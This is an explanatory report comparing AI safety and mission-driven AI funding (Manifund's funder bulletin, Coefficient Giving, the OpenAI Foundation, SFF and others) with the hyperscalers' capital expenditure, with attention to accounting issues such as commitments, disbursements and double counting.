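# How philanthropic and mission-driven AI funding compares in size with commercial AI investment

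## The question and the accounting it needs

Technology companies fund artificial intelligence (AI) by buying the chips and data centres that run AI models. Investors buy shares in the firms that build the models, and governments pay for university research. Foundations and wealthy donors give grants, some of which are AI safety funding, which pays for research, policy work or training to reduce serious harm from advanced AI.

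Manifund, a platform where donors publicly fund charitable projects, lists the main AI safety funders in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). As of November 1, the thirteen funders listed expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, based on a simple sum of their figures. The same sum for 2025 is about $566 million, so their giving is expected to more than triple in a year.

Philanthropic and mission-driven AI funding is still tiny next to the capital expenditure (capex) of the hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centres. Capex is spending on assets that last more than a year, such as servers and buildings. The four hyperscalers that matter most here are Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft and Meta. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up their October capex forecasts for 2026 and got $720–740 billion. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge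 puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, also puts the total above $720 billion, nearly three times the level of two years earlier.

If the four companies spend $730 billion a year, the middle of the range, the ratio of AI safety giving to their spending is about 1 to 400. They would spend $2 billion a day, and in roughly 22 hours they would spend as much as AI safety donors give in a year.

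The $1.85 billion is a rough number, because many of the entries are best guesses from public information and some money is counted twice, where one funder on the list gives to another. But these errors have little effect on the ratio. Removing every funder that expects to give less than $50 million would change it to about 1 to 430. For the ratio to be 1 to 100, Manifund would have to have missed more than $5 billion.

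The harder problem is that the two numbers measure different things. The $1.85 billion consists largely of donors' pledges, mostly to pay people for research and policy work. The $730 billion is what companies have budgeted for machines and buildings, on which they expect to earn a return. The ratio between the two doesn't by itself show whether AI is safe, just as comparing a town's budget for fire inspectors with the price of all its new houses wouldn't show whether the houses are safe.

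### Who asks, and why

Grantmakers are already asking questions of this sort. Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, wrote a list of them for an AI safety strategy summit in October. One question in the published version, *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), is how much of the field's money would disappear if AI companies lost most of their value.

The size comparison matters most to funders and small builders who want AI to strengthen human judgment and not replace it. One such funder is Jaan Tallinn, who finances much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantmaking. Manifund's summary of his priorities includes speed limits and off-switches for AI, and also "AI assistance for human intelligence". The Survival and Flourishing Fund set aside $2–4 million in 2026 for a round on human self-enhancement and empowerment. People with ideas for new projects can apply for smaller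 seed grants, of $20,000 to $200,000, from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes grants.

Even the largest of those seed grants is less than one three-millionth of the hyperscalers' capex. If influence over AI were roughly proportional to spending, the applicant would do better to work on something else. But the gap may mostly reflect the price of chips, in which case a small grant for something nobody else funds could do a great deal. Choosing between these readings requires knowing what each sum buys and when.

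### What the figures count

A flow is an amount over a period, such as a year's grants. A stock is an amount at one moment, such as an account balance. People often confuse the two when they write about philanthropy, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in the company behind ChatGPT, shows how large the error can be. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes The New York Times on the foundation's latest tax filing, reports that the foundation held about $167 billion at the end of 2025. It awarded about $41 million in grants that year, or about one four-thousandth as much.

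Comparing the foundation's $167 billion in assets with the hyperscalers' $730 billion building programme would overstate philanthropy's relative size, making it look nearly a quarter as large. The foundation could give its assets away only once, whereas Fitzgerald reports that the four companies have already indicated they will spend more in 2027 than in 2026.

The $167 billion is also almost entirely the estimated value of shares in OpenAI and rights to more of them, not cash. A venture round is the cash a young company takes in by selling new shares to investors. The company's valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the total number of shares. A start-up that sells a tenth of itself for $10 million therefore has a valuation of $100 million, though it has raised only $10 million.

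The same arithmetic applies to the largest charitable pledges in AI. Anthropic, a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models), has pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund. Pillai (2026), in *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy*, put the pledge at $48 billion, which implies a valuation of about $960 billion. Anthropic has since sold shares on the stock market. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. These pledges could become enormous gifts, but pledged shares are not yet grants, and their value changes with the share price. Chen asks how likely it is that the frontier labs will lose about 80% of their value within two years. After a fall of that size, the $48 billion pledge would be worth less than $10 billion.

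Even money that a funder has definitely decided to give away passes through stages. A plan is what the funder intends to spend. A commitment is money formally promised, often for several years, and a disbursement is money actually paid out in a given period. The OpenAI Foundation went through all of these in 2026, and the figures differ a lot:

- In March, Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, announced the plan as chair of the foundation's board: at least $1 billion over the next year, for disease research, jobs and community programmes as well as for "AI resilience", its name for preparing society for the risks of AI.
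- By late September the foundation had announced commitments of $815 million and approved grant agreements for more than $750 million. It had paid out nearly $200 million. The figures come from the trade publication Inside Philanthropy, by way of Manifund.
- By December 4, approvals over the previous eight months had reached $1 billion and payments had reached hundreds of millions, according to a news brief, TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* (2026).

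In September, there were sources for two different figures for the foundation's giving, $200 million and $1 billion. Both totals cover all of its programmes, not just AI safety. Manifund tentatively estimates the foundation's AI safety giving at $250 million for 2026, because the foundation has not published a list of its AI resilience grants that would give an exact figure.

Multi-year commitments also complicate the comparison. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for more than half of the $1.85 billion, and it reports what it commits. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) includes among its examples more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which gathers data on AI progress. Together these two commitments total about $138 million, or about $58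 million a year if spread evenly over their terms. When funders sign many such grants in one year, counting commitments overstates the money the field receives that year.

Manifund's column for 2026 adds together different kinds of figures. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is a forecast of commitments. The $100 million for Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, is the upper limit of a plan that covers all of its focus areas, including animal welfare. The figures for BlueDot Impact and Manifund itself are payments up to November 1, scaled up to a full year. This mix makes the total imprecise, but it is probably good enough for an order-of-magnitude estimate.

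Corporate funding goes through the same stages, but its planned spending is closer to money actually spent. By the end of September, the four hyperscalers had spent more than $515 billion, about 70% of the year's forecast. Fitzgerald notes that Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at that point, more than all four companies plan to spend on capex in 2026. Comparing donors' promises with companies' promises gives a much more lopsided ratio than 1 to 400.

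Capex also differs from operating expenditure, which covers a year's running costs, such as salaries, electricity and rent. A company deducts running costs from profit straight away, but spreads the cost of an asset over the years it expects to use it. A server that costs $60,000 and lasts six years adds $10,000 a year to expenses, even though the company paid the full $60,000 at the start. Alphabet usually assumes a six-year life for servers and networking equipment, which made up about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter of 2026. The rest went on data centres, with lives of seven to 40 years.

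Grants for AI safety mostly pay for running costs. Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it supports to budget more for computing and higher salaries, and neither normally pays for a building. The headline ratio therefore mostly compares people's pay with the price of machines. It leaves out most of what the hyperscalers pay their own staff, including any who work on safety. Both sides of the ratio can also include spending on the same chip. When a safety group rents computing time from Amazon, the rent is an operating cost for the group and revenue for Amazon, which bought the chip out of its capex.

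A grant is a gift, so the funder gets no ownership or repayment. On October 1, the OpenAI Foundation announced $50 million in unrestricted grants to 163 local nonprofits, an average of about $307,000 each (*Supporting Communities*, 2026). An equity investment buys a share of a company, and the investor may get the money back several times over or lose it all.

Some of Coefficient Giving's funding is hard to classify. It invests in some for-profit AI and biosecurity companies and by default donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its work on AI policy stays free of any financial interest in those companies. Whether to count this money as AI safety funding, global health funding or investment is partly a matter of taste, but counting it under all three is clearly wrong. The sums are large enough for this to matter. Manifund reports that, according to the malaria charity,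 Coefficient Giving expects such investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027.

### Borders that blur

The accounting also distinguishes money for agents from money for augmentation tools. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. For example, a coding agent given a bug report finds the cause, rewrites the code, runs the tests and submits the fix. An augmentation tool is AI software that improves a person's own thinking or work while the person still makes the decisions. An example is a program that points out the weakest step in a draft argument and lets the writer decide whether to fix it.

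Many products are harder to classify. The same underlying model can power both agents and augmentation tools, and the same coding program may suggest one line to a careful engineer and write an entire application for a hurried one. Someone who approves every step of an agent's work without reading it is formally in charge but in practice isn't deciding anything. Spending is even harder to divide, because one server can run both agents and augmentation tools at different times, and the hyperscalers' capex forecasts don't list either separately. Funding labeled "agent" may even be for safety. In October the chipmaker Nvidia committed computing time, which it valued at $250 million over five years, to British research on the safety and security of agents. Manifund mentions this commitment but leaves it out of the table.

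Epistemics funding is money for tools and institutions that help people reason, forecast, check claims or decide together. A grant to a website where people forecast elections is epistemics funding, while a grant to study how to keep an untrustworthy AI system from doing damage is AI safety funding. But donors do not separate the two. Macroscopic gives to "reason & democracy" as well as AI safety. The Transformative AI Fund, a small fund for early-stage safety work, lists forecasting among its interests. The AI safety table includes Lightcone Commons, a new scheme through which several donors allocate grants together, with an expected $45 million. Its donors have decided to give $275,000 to Manifold Markets, a forecasting site where users bet on future events.

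Epoch AI is a larger and harder case. Coefficient Giving funds it through its AI safety work but describes it as "a public source of truth on the trajectory of AI", which fits an epistemic institution. The grant works out at about $23 million a year, several times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund set aside for its round on human self-enhancement and empowerment.

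## Philanthropic grants for AI safety

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder on Manifund's list, gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient's staff work out where the money should go. Other donors are becoming a significant source of funds, and supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient directed to all causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

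### From donor to grantee

A grant at Coefficient Giving usually begins with a staff member looking for something to fund, though the organisation also publishes requests for proposals that describe the work it wants and invite applications. A grantmaker investigates the idea and recommends an amount. Coefficient reported in September that a typical grant then needs active approval from only one other person. In one case, it approved $10 million 12 days after the first conversation, to help Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Approval commits Coefficient to the grant, which it then pays, sometimes over several years.

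Staffed foundations are short of people who can judge grants. Coefficient describes staff time as the main limit on its impact. Manifund estimates that the equivalent of 75 Coefficient staff work on AI safety, so each would have to grant about $13 million this year. Funders also hire from one another. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Trefethen, the OpenAI Foundation's head of life sciences, previously ran a similar portfolio at Coefficient. The OpenAI Foundation has also hired the former head of AI safety at Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt.

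Some donors get advice on where to give but keep control of their money. Longview Philanthropy designs giving strategies and recommends grants for people who give at least $1 million a year. It runs a few funds of its own, but most of the money it influences goes directly from donors to grantees.

In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had twelve part-time recommenders, in tracks named Main, Fairness and Freedom, who advised the donor Jaan Tallinn (SFF, *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). The "S" in "S-Process" stands for "Simulation" (SFF, *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024). Recommenders estimate the marginal value of funding each applicant, meaning the good done by the next dollar rather than the average dollar. For example, if the first $100,000 would pay for a lab's only engineer and the next $100,000 for a nicer office, a sensible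 recommender would give the first sum a high value and the second a low one, and would fund another lab's engineer before the office.

These estimates remain useful beyond the grants Tallinn funds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists recommendations beyond the level he was funding, so that other donors could take them up.

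The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) told applicants for 2026 that they would need a Speculation Grant to guarantee review by its panel. About 40 people, called speculators, can approve these faster grants, each from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. A project can therefore get money from SFF twice, first from a single speculator and later on the panel's advice.

A pooled fund combines several donors' money and lets one team spend it. Astralis, a British and Swedish foundation, pools money from "well over a dozen donors" and takes none from major AI companies or their employees. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) pools money for urgent gaps and has made more than 150 grants since September 2023 with about one full-time employee. Lightcone Commons also pools donors' money, but it uses a panel like SFF's and charges 5% on top of the grants. It also lets some people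 make grants immediately, then reimburses them from the next round.

On Manifund's platform, a donor can give a budget to a regrantor, who decides alone which projects to fund. Everything is public, and a grant can take only days. From the start of 2026 to November 1, the platform moved $7.05 million to about 167 projects, or roughly $42,000 each.

BlueDot Impact's rapid grants are smaller still, averaging about $3,000. Applying takes about 15 minutes, and a decision takes five days on average. By November 1, BlueDot had made 1,181 rapid grants and 95 career transition grants, which averaged about $59,000 and went to people switching to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. Together these 1,276 grants come to $9.15 million. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution, is more than 17 times that total.

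### The main funders

The table gives Manifund's figures in millions of dollars. The last column shows what type of figure each 2026 number is.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Forecast of commitments |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Target from a web page since removed |
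| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Upper limit of a plan for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | Plan; over $60 million "mobilized" by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Grants recommended in its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Expected size of its first round |
| AISTOF | 15 | 40 | Private communication with Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Manifund's estimate |
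| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Grants to November 1, scaled up |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 | Estimate from a pledge of €50 million over three to seven years |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Donations to November 1, scaled up |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 | Money left by its predecessor |
| **Gross total** | **about 566** | **about 1,852** | |

Coefficient's share of the total falls from 72% to 54% because other funders are growing even faster. Part of their growth comes from missing data, since the 2025 total counts "no figure" as zero. Astralis has no 2025 figure, but it had already spent more than $30 million in its first 18 months. If it spent all of that in 2025, the year's total would be about $596 million, and giving would still triple in 2026.

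The table also leaves out many funders, most of them small by comparison. The Future of Life Institute, for instance, lists eight grants for 2025 that total $7.08 million. Manifund's Trace database, launched in August, covers more than 800 of these smaller funders, but its figures are no more certain than the table's. It estimates AISTOF's 2026 giving at $25 million, while the table lists $40 million.

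This funding is very recent. In one of the early estimates of the field's size, Sebastian Farquhar put spending for 2017 at about $9 million. In 2019 Coefficient gave its first $250,000 to the student side project that became MATS, now a large training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS began with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. By 2023 SFF alone was giving $33 million a year across its causes, and in 2024 Coefficient committed $168 million to AI safety.

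The increase from $9 million to $566 million is 63-fold over eight years, or about 68% a year. Farquhar and Manifund used different methods, so the growth rate is approximate, but the increase would still be large after any plausible correction. Trace records $3.5 billion of AI safety grants in total, some from as early as 2007. Funders expect to give more than half that amount in 2026.

### Why Coefficient Giving has three figures for 2025

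Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, reports its giving in some detail, but its total for 2025 is still hard to determine. It reported $351 million of commitments that year for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations). Its public database lists 189 grants in 2025 from its Navigating Transformative AI Fund, worth $324.3 million. Manifund also counts 43 grants worth $85.0 million from a second fund, the GCR Opportunities Fund (for global catastrophic risks), which brings the total to $409.3 million.

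Unpublished grants probably explain some of the gap between $324 million and $351 million. The CEO letter mentions more than 200 grants for technical AI safety alone, which is more than the database lists for the whole fund. Some of the $351 million may also have come from the second fund, in which case less is missing. Manifund's $409 million could be too low, because it leaves out unpublished grants, or too high, because it includes everything in a fund whose name covers more than AI. Totals in the database also change after they are published. The second fund's total for 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million in the second half of September.

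Coefficient's $351 million is the best 2025 figure for measuring growth, because Coefficient also gives figures for 2024 and 2026 on what looks like the same basis. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and in September it was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Its commitments therefore roughly doubled in 2025 and were on track to nearly triple in 2026. Manifund's table shows an increase of only 2.4 times because it compares $409 million from a database with Coefficient's $1 billion forecast.

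Coefficient Giving gave $157 million through its technical AI safety team in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024, but that is only part of its AI funding. The $1 billion it directed in 2025 went to all its causes, including global health and farm animals, while the $1 billion for 2026 is for AI safety alone. The equal totals therefore don't mean that AI safety funding stayed the same.

Sources differ on what the $1 billion figure for 2026 covers. Manifund's profile describes the money as going to "catastrophic risks", which would normally include biosecurity. Coefficient, the funder, counts biosecurity separately in its own post, at more than $150 million so far this year, and its description is probably more reliable.

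The database is even less complete for 2026. It shows about $287 million from the two funds together, but Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety in August alone.

### Several years of money in one year

Multi-year awards also make 2026 funding look larger than it is. The table below compares Resolution with the Redwood Research and Epoch AI commitments. Coefficient hasn't published a term for Resolution, so the three-year term in the table is an assumption.

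| Award | Total ($ million) | Term | Average per year ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 160 | Three years (assumed) | 53 |
| Redwood Research | 70 | Two years | 35 |
| Epoch AI | 68 | Three years | 23 |
| **Total** | **298** | | **111** |

Spreading these three awards out reduces the 2026 figure by $187 million. The reduction would be $160 million if Resolution's term were two years, and $208 million if it were five.

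That correction is incomplete, because money promised in earlier years also arrives in 2026. It is fairer to spread out every year's commitments. If Coefficient paid half of each year's commitments in the year it made them and half in the next, its grantees would receive about $260 million in 2025 and $675 million in 2026, instead of $351 million and $1 billion. The 2026 total for all thirteen funders would drop to about $1.53 billion, and its ratio to the hyperscalers' capex would fall from about 1:400 to about 1:480.

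The real payment schedule is surely less regular than this, but a funder that is growing quickly and makes long grants will always commit more in a year than it pays out. Grantees receive the difference in later years. On the same assumption, they would receive $500 million in 2027 even if Coefficient made no new grants that year.

### Money counted twice

The same dollar can also appear in two rows of the funder table. In 2025, Coefficient awarded BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes its own grants. If Coefficient's money pays for them, the same dollars count as Coefficient's giving in 2025 and again as BlueDot's in 2026, which inflates the 2026 total.

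Manifund's bulletin contains enough detail to put a rough limit on the problem for 2026:

- BlueDot expects to give about $11 million, and all of it could have come from Coefficient or another funder on the list.
- The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August, put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons. That money also appears in the row for its successor, the Transformative AI Fund.
- AISTOF made $2.8 million of its grants through Manifund.
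- Moskovitz is paying for $29 million of SFF's main round and planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. Coefficient's $1 billion may or may not include this money.

If all of these sums are duplicates, the total is too high by about $50 million, or less than 3%. There may be other duplicates, especially at Longview, whose clients could also be giving through pooled funds. Still, Manifund seems right that double counting doesn't change the overall picture. Spreading multi-year awards over the years they cover has several times as large an effect.

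Pooled funds with outside partners are harder to break down by donor. AISTOF and Schmidt Sciences back the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million run by the British government's AI Security Institute. AI companies back it too, and the partners haven't published what each pays.

### Targets and results

Very little of the 2026 total comes from grants that funders have already made. The figures for SFF, BlueDot and Manifund are based mainly on actual decisions, and they add up to $83 million, under 5% of the total. Coefficient has certainly committed hundreds of millions as well, but its $1 billion figure is still a forecast.

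Forecasts in this field have been poor, and recently too low. In March, Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not "increase dramatically in 2026", because some teams would focus on starting new organisations that could grow later. But six months later, its AI giving was on track to nearly triple.

SFF's main round also exceeded its estimate of $14–28 million, as the panel recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants. Most of the difference came from Moskovitz, who joined Tallinn as a second funder, but Tallinn's $34.10 million alone exceeded the estimate. The Freedom Track received $31.22 million against an estimate of $2–4 million, and the Main Track received $13.49 million. By November 1, SFF had not reported results for three smaller themed rounds, which it expected to add $6–12 million.

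SFF's recommendations aren't final, so a count based on the first announcement would include money that nobody will receive. SFF cut the total by about $1.4 million in the two weeks after it announced the round. In October it publicly withdrew one recommendation over statements by the grantee, who had already received a Speculation Grant. Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company that organises the rounds, admitted that the process had caused confusion and delays, and that some applications had not gone forward despite the evaluators' support.

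Other funders may fall short of their targets. Longview once had a page saying it aimed to move $200 million in 2026. It has since removed the page, and a later job posting said only that 2026 would be "substantially bigger" than 2025, when it directed over $75 million to all its causes. If Longview only doubled that amount, its row would fall by at least $50 million. Schmidt Sciences closed three calls for AI safety proposals between May and August and had named no winners by November 1, so some of its $20 million could be delayed until 2027.

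### The OpenAI Foundation's grants in 2026

The OpenAI Foundation's entry for 2026 is the second largest and the least certain. The foundation gave away only $7.6 million in 2024, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* (2026). It awarded $41 million in 2025. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports that $40.5 million of this went to 208 community groups that December. Manifund is therefore right to enter zero for the foundation's AI safety grants in 2025.

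Many of the grants the foundation has announced in 2026 aren't for AI safety either:

- In April it announced $100 million for life sciences, starting with Alzheimer's disease.
- In September it added more than $125 million for open health data, as reported by Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*.
- Community nonprofits received $9.5 million left over from the 2025 fund and $50 million from the 2026 one.
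- In October it announced a $50 million partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation to improve city services with AI.

The AI safety money is in a programme for "AI resilience". Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs it, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* in June that the foundation was "working to finalize" more than $130 million in grants. The programme has four areas: defence against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. The first three fit a reasonable definition of AI safety funding, but research on how chatbots affect teenagers mostly doesn't. If the four areas got equal shares, which is purely an assumption, about $33 million would go to model safety.

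Manifund's estimate of $250 million is nearly double the amount Zaremba mentioned. The estimate may be reasonable, since Zaremba promised "more to come" and the foundation has since approved grants quickly. But the foundation had not published a list of AI resilience grants by November 1, and it takes no applications for AI safety work. If its total for the year is $130 million instead of $250 million, the total for all thirteen funders falls to about $1.73 billion.

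The four items above and the $130 million total about $465 million, less than half of the $1 billion in approvals that Gelonghui, a Chinese financial news service, reported on December 4. Some of the rest is presumably for a programme on jobs and the economy, and some may be for AI resilience.

By late September, the foundation had paid out nearly $200 million, roughly a quarter of the more than $750 million it had approved. If the approved total included the $130 million for AI resilience, and the foundation was paying that money out at the same rate, the groups doing that work had received about $35 million.

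## Money for reasoning tools and mission-driven companies

Some of the same funders also pay for tools that help people reason, but they spend far less on them. The programmes that clearly fund such tools and publish their figures total between $2.6 million and $5.3 million for 2026, and most of that may go to biology, not software. Much more money reaches companies that say they have a public purpose, though how much more depends almost entirely on which companies' claims one believes.

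### Grants for better reasoning

In 2025 the Future of Life Foundation (FLF), which helps start new organisations, ran one of the most focused programmes, a 12-week fellowship for people building AI tools for reasoning and coordination. Each fellow's stipend was $25,000 to $50,000, so a class of 30 would have cost $0.75–1.5 million in stipends. An organiser, replying to readers on the newsletter of the research group Forethought, wrote that more fellowships were uncertain but that several of the 2025 projects were continuing with FLF's support.

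The foundation ran a competition in 2026 with about $200,000 in prizes, and on October 1 it announced more than $200,000 in awards. FLF's *Lab leaks, black holes, and eggs* (2026) asked entrants to use AI to build bodies of evidence that other people could check and extend. The test cases were the origin of COVID-19, the risk that a particle collider creates a dangerous black hole, and whether eggs are good for you. COVID-19 is the hardest. Two people debated it for 15 hours with $100,000 at stake, and both judges decided that the virus had jumped from animals. Yet six independent statistical analyses of the same evidence gave answers spanning 23 orders of magnitude. A good tool would let a reader find the few assumptions behind such a gap.

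The Cosmos Institute, a nonprofit, makes even smaller grants to far more people. Its *Cosmos Grants are back!* (2026) announces grants of $1,000 to $10,000, occasionally more, for prototypes that support human autonomy or truth-seeking. Anyone can apply, and grantees have 90 days to build one. *Announcing 80 New Cosmos Grantees* describes the institute's largest group so far. One grantee is making a lab notebook that prompts scientists for their own judgment before it offers an AI interpretation, and another is making an examiner that questions people aloud about their ideas. Both are augmentation tools, but the same list includes a test of whether long conversations lead AI models to scheme, which is closer to AI safety research.

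At the usual grant sizes, the 80 projects would cost between $80,000 and $800,000, which fits what Cosmos has said about its budget. In May 2025, FIRE (2025) announced that Cosmos was launching a $1 million truth-seeking programme with the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group. The programme took 27 people in its first round and 24 in its second, and 33 of the latest 80 projects are in the same track. At $10,000 each, these 84 grants would total $840,000. According to Cosmos Institute's *Fast Grants*, the $1 million includes donated computing credits, so the cash available is less.

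Forecasting platforms add little to the 2026 total. The only clear amount is the $275,000 that donors on Lightcone Commons decided to give Manifold Markets. Some past grants were larger. For example, Coefficient Giving gave the forecasting site Metaculus several million dollars, starting in 2022. The Foresight Institute, which funds early-stage science and technology, may add something in 2027. Its latest call for proposals covers how people can stay in control as they delegate more to AI, and Manifund reports typical grants of $30,000 to $100,000. Applications closed on October 31, and decisions take about three months.

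The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has the largest budget of these programmes, $2–4 million for its round on human self-enhancement and empowerment. The fund gives antibiotics and eyeglasses as past examples of enhancement, though the round's name seems to describe augmentation tools. It wants technical research on new enhancements and philosophical research on how to use them, and argues that more intelligent humans would have a better chance of keeping pace with AI. The wish list in *SFF's HSEE grant round* (2026), a post that points researchers to the round, includes brain interfaces, brain gene editing and chromosome engineering, none of which is AI software. The fund's panel may have chosen differently, but it had not published its recommendations by November 1.

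### How much rests on the label

The table starts with the clearest cases and adds others one at a time. It includes only programmes with published amounts. The Cosmos figure is its usual grant sizes multiplied by 80.

| What is included | Amount for 2026 ($ million) | Running total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| FLF prizes, Cosmos grants, Manifold Markets | 0.6–1.3 | 0.6–1.3 |
| SFF's self-enhancement round | 2–4 | 2.6–5.3 |
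| Epoch AI, one year's share of its grant | 23 | 25–28 |
| Humanity AI, a fifth of its five-year pledge | 100 | 125–128 |
| OpenAI Foundation's grants to community nonprofits | 59.5 | 185–187 |

The total in the last row is more than a hundred times the total in the first, though no funder gives any more money. The first row is the best estimate of funding for software that helps people reason, and the hyperscalers spend that amount on capital expenditure in about a minute.

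Coefficient's AI safety giving already includes the Epoch AI grant, so adding the two categories together would count that grant twice.

The case for the last two rows is much weaker. Humanity AI, a coalition of foundations that supports work on AI in the arts, labour, democracy, education and security, plans to spend more than $500 million over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People*. Some of this is probably epistemics funding, but grants for musicians or warehouse workers mostly aren't. The $500 million is also only planned. By May the coalition's pooled fund had announced just over $18 million, including $10 million for an open call still to come, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). Members such as MacArthur also make their own grants towards the total. Using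 the $18 million instead of the $100 million would make the running total $43–46 million.

The OpenAI Foundation says its community grants reflect a belief that communities, workers and patients should shape AI. The grants are unrestricted, so recipients can also spend them on costs unrelated to AI, such as rent.

The table also omits some grants that clearly belong in it. Macroscopic doesn't publish how much it gives to "reason & democracy", and the Future of Life Foundation pays for staff and projects as well as prizes. The similarly named Future of Life Institute, a separate organisation, has made two grants that are large for this field. Kindora's funder profile, *Future of Life Institute*, lists $2.95 million to the Improve the News Foundation and $3.25 million for truth-finding tools. The institute's largest grant in 2025 was $2.3 million, so both must come from other years. Together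 they exceed the table's second running total, so one donor could double the field's funding in a year without outsiders noticing.

### Who invests, and for what return

Some grant-funded prototypes become companies. Cheng-Wei Hu, for example, used a Cosmos grant to build a tool that turns text into diagrams, then founded a start-up around it. Such a company usually needs more than $10,000, which it can raise by selling shares. In a mission-driven company, the founders or investors accept a stated public purpose as a constraint on profit.

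ImpactAlpha's *Impact investors seek to assert human agency over the future of AI* found few dedicated funds for "good AI". One of them is Mozilla Ventures, a $35 million fund set up by the nonprofit Mozilla Foundation. It has made about 55 investments, an average of at most about $640,000 each. Some grantmakers, such as Macroscopic and SFF, also invest. Companies can apply to SFF for either an investment or a "non-dilutive" grant, for which they give up no shares. BlueDot Impact can fund some for-profit projects through its seed grants.

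These investors expect very different returns. A foundation may accept a low return, or none, if the company does enough good. A venture fund has to repay its backers, and since most start-ups fail, it needs a few enormous successes. Suppose a fund puts $1 million into each of ten companies. Seven fail and two return what the fund invested. To triple its money, the fund needs $28 million from the tenth. It will therefore want every company to aim for a return that large, even one that could do useful work for years at a modest size.

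Mozilla Ventures' *(Human) agents of impact are shaping the algorithm for ‘good AI’* quotes Susan Bratton, who argued that five to seven years isn't necessarily long enough to build a safe and auditable platform. Astrid Scholz wanted more revenue-based finance, in which investors take a share of sales. For example, a company might receive $1 million and pay investors 5% of its revenue until they have received $1.5 million. The investors never own shares, so they can't vote to change the company's purpose. But many young AI companies have no revenue, so they couldn't make these payments.

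### Halcyon Futures and the money that follows

Halcyon Futures combines grants and investments. Mike McCormick, a former venture capitalist, started it as a nonprofit and later added a venture fund, as he discussed with Shaughnessy (2025) in *Mike McCormick*. Halcyon offers up to $500,000 to people changing careers and up to $3 million to new nonprofits. It invests "up to $5M, and sometimes much more" in companies. A founder could in principle get a grant to leave a job, help setting up a company, and then an investment in it.

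Halcyon mostly works on AI safety and related fields, not on augmentation tools. MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)* describes Matican's investments and incubations as covering cyber defence, biosecurity, and the verification and control of frontier AI.

Halcyon reports that it has launched 30 organisations and companies, and that they have raised $500 million in follow-on funding from other funders and investors. An earlier profile of McCormick, copied by the start-up directory Founder Lodge, put the totals at more than 20 organisations and more than $300 million. The current figures average about $17 million per organisation, but a few large rounds could account for most of the money.

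The $500 million is follow-on money from other funders, not Halcyon's own spending, and it doesn't show whether Halcyon caused them to spend it. It also overlaps with other counts. Follow-on money for a nonprofit could be a Coefficient grant already in the philanthropic total, and follow-on money for a company could be a venture round. The grants directory Granted AI lists Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models, in Halcyon's venture portfolio. Goodfire announced a $150 million round in February 2026. If Halcyon's total includes that round, adding the two figures counts the round twice.

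### What protects the mission

Many American start-ups incorporate in Delaware, where a company can become a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public benefit named in its charter and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Directors who give up profit for the public's sake would be easier to sue in an ordinary corporation.

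This does more to protect directors who want to pursue the public benefit than to restrain those who don't. Only shareholders, not the people the company is supposed to benefit, can sue the directors for getting the balance wrong, and in a private company those suing must together hold at least 2% of the shares. Shareholders can also usually remove the company's public benefit status by majority vote. Elon Musk's xAI, incorporated under a similar law in Nevada, dropped its status in 2024.

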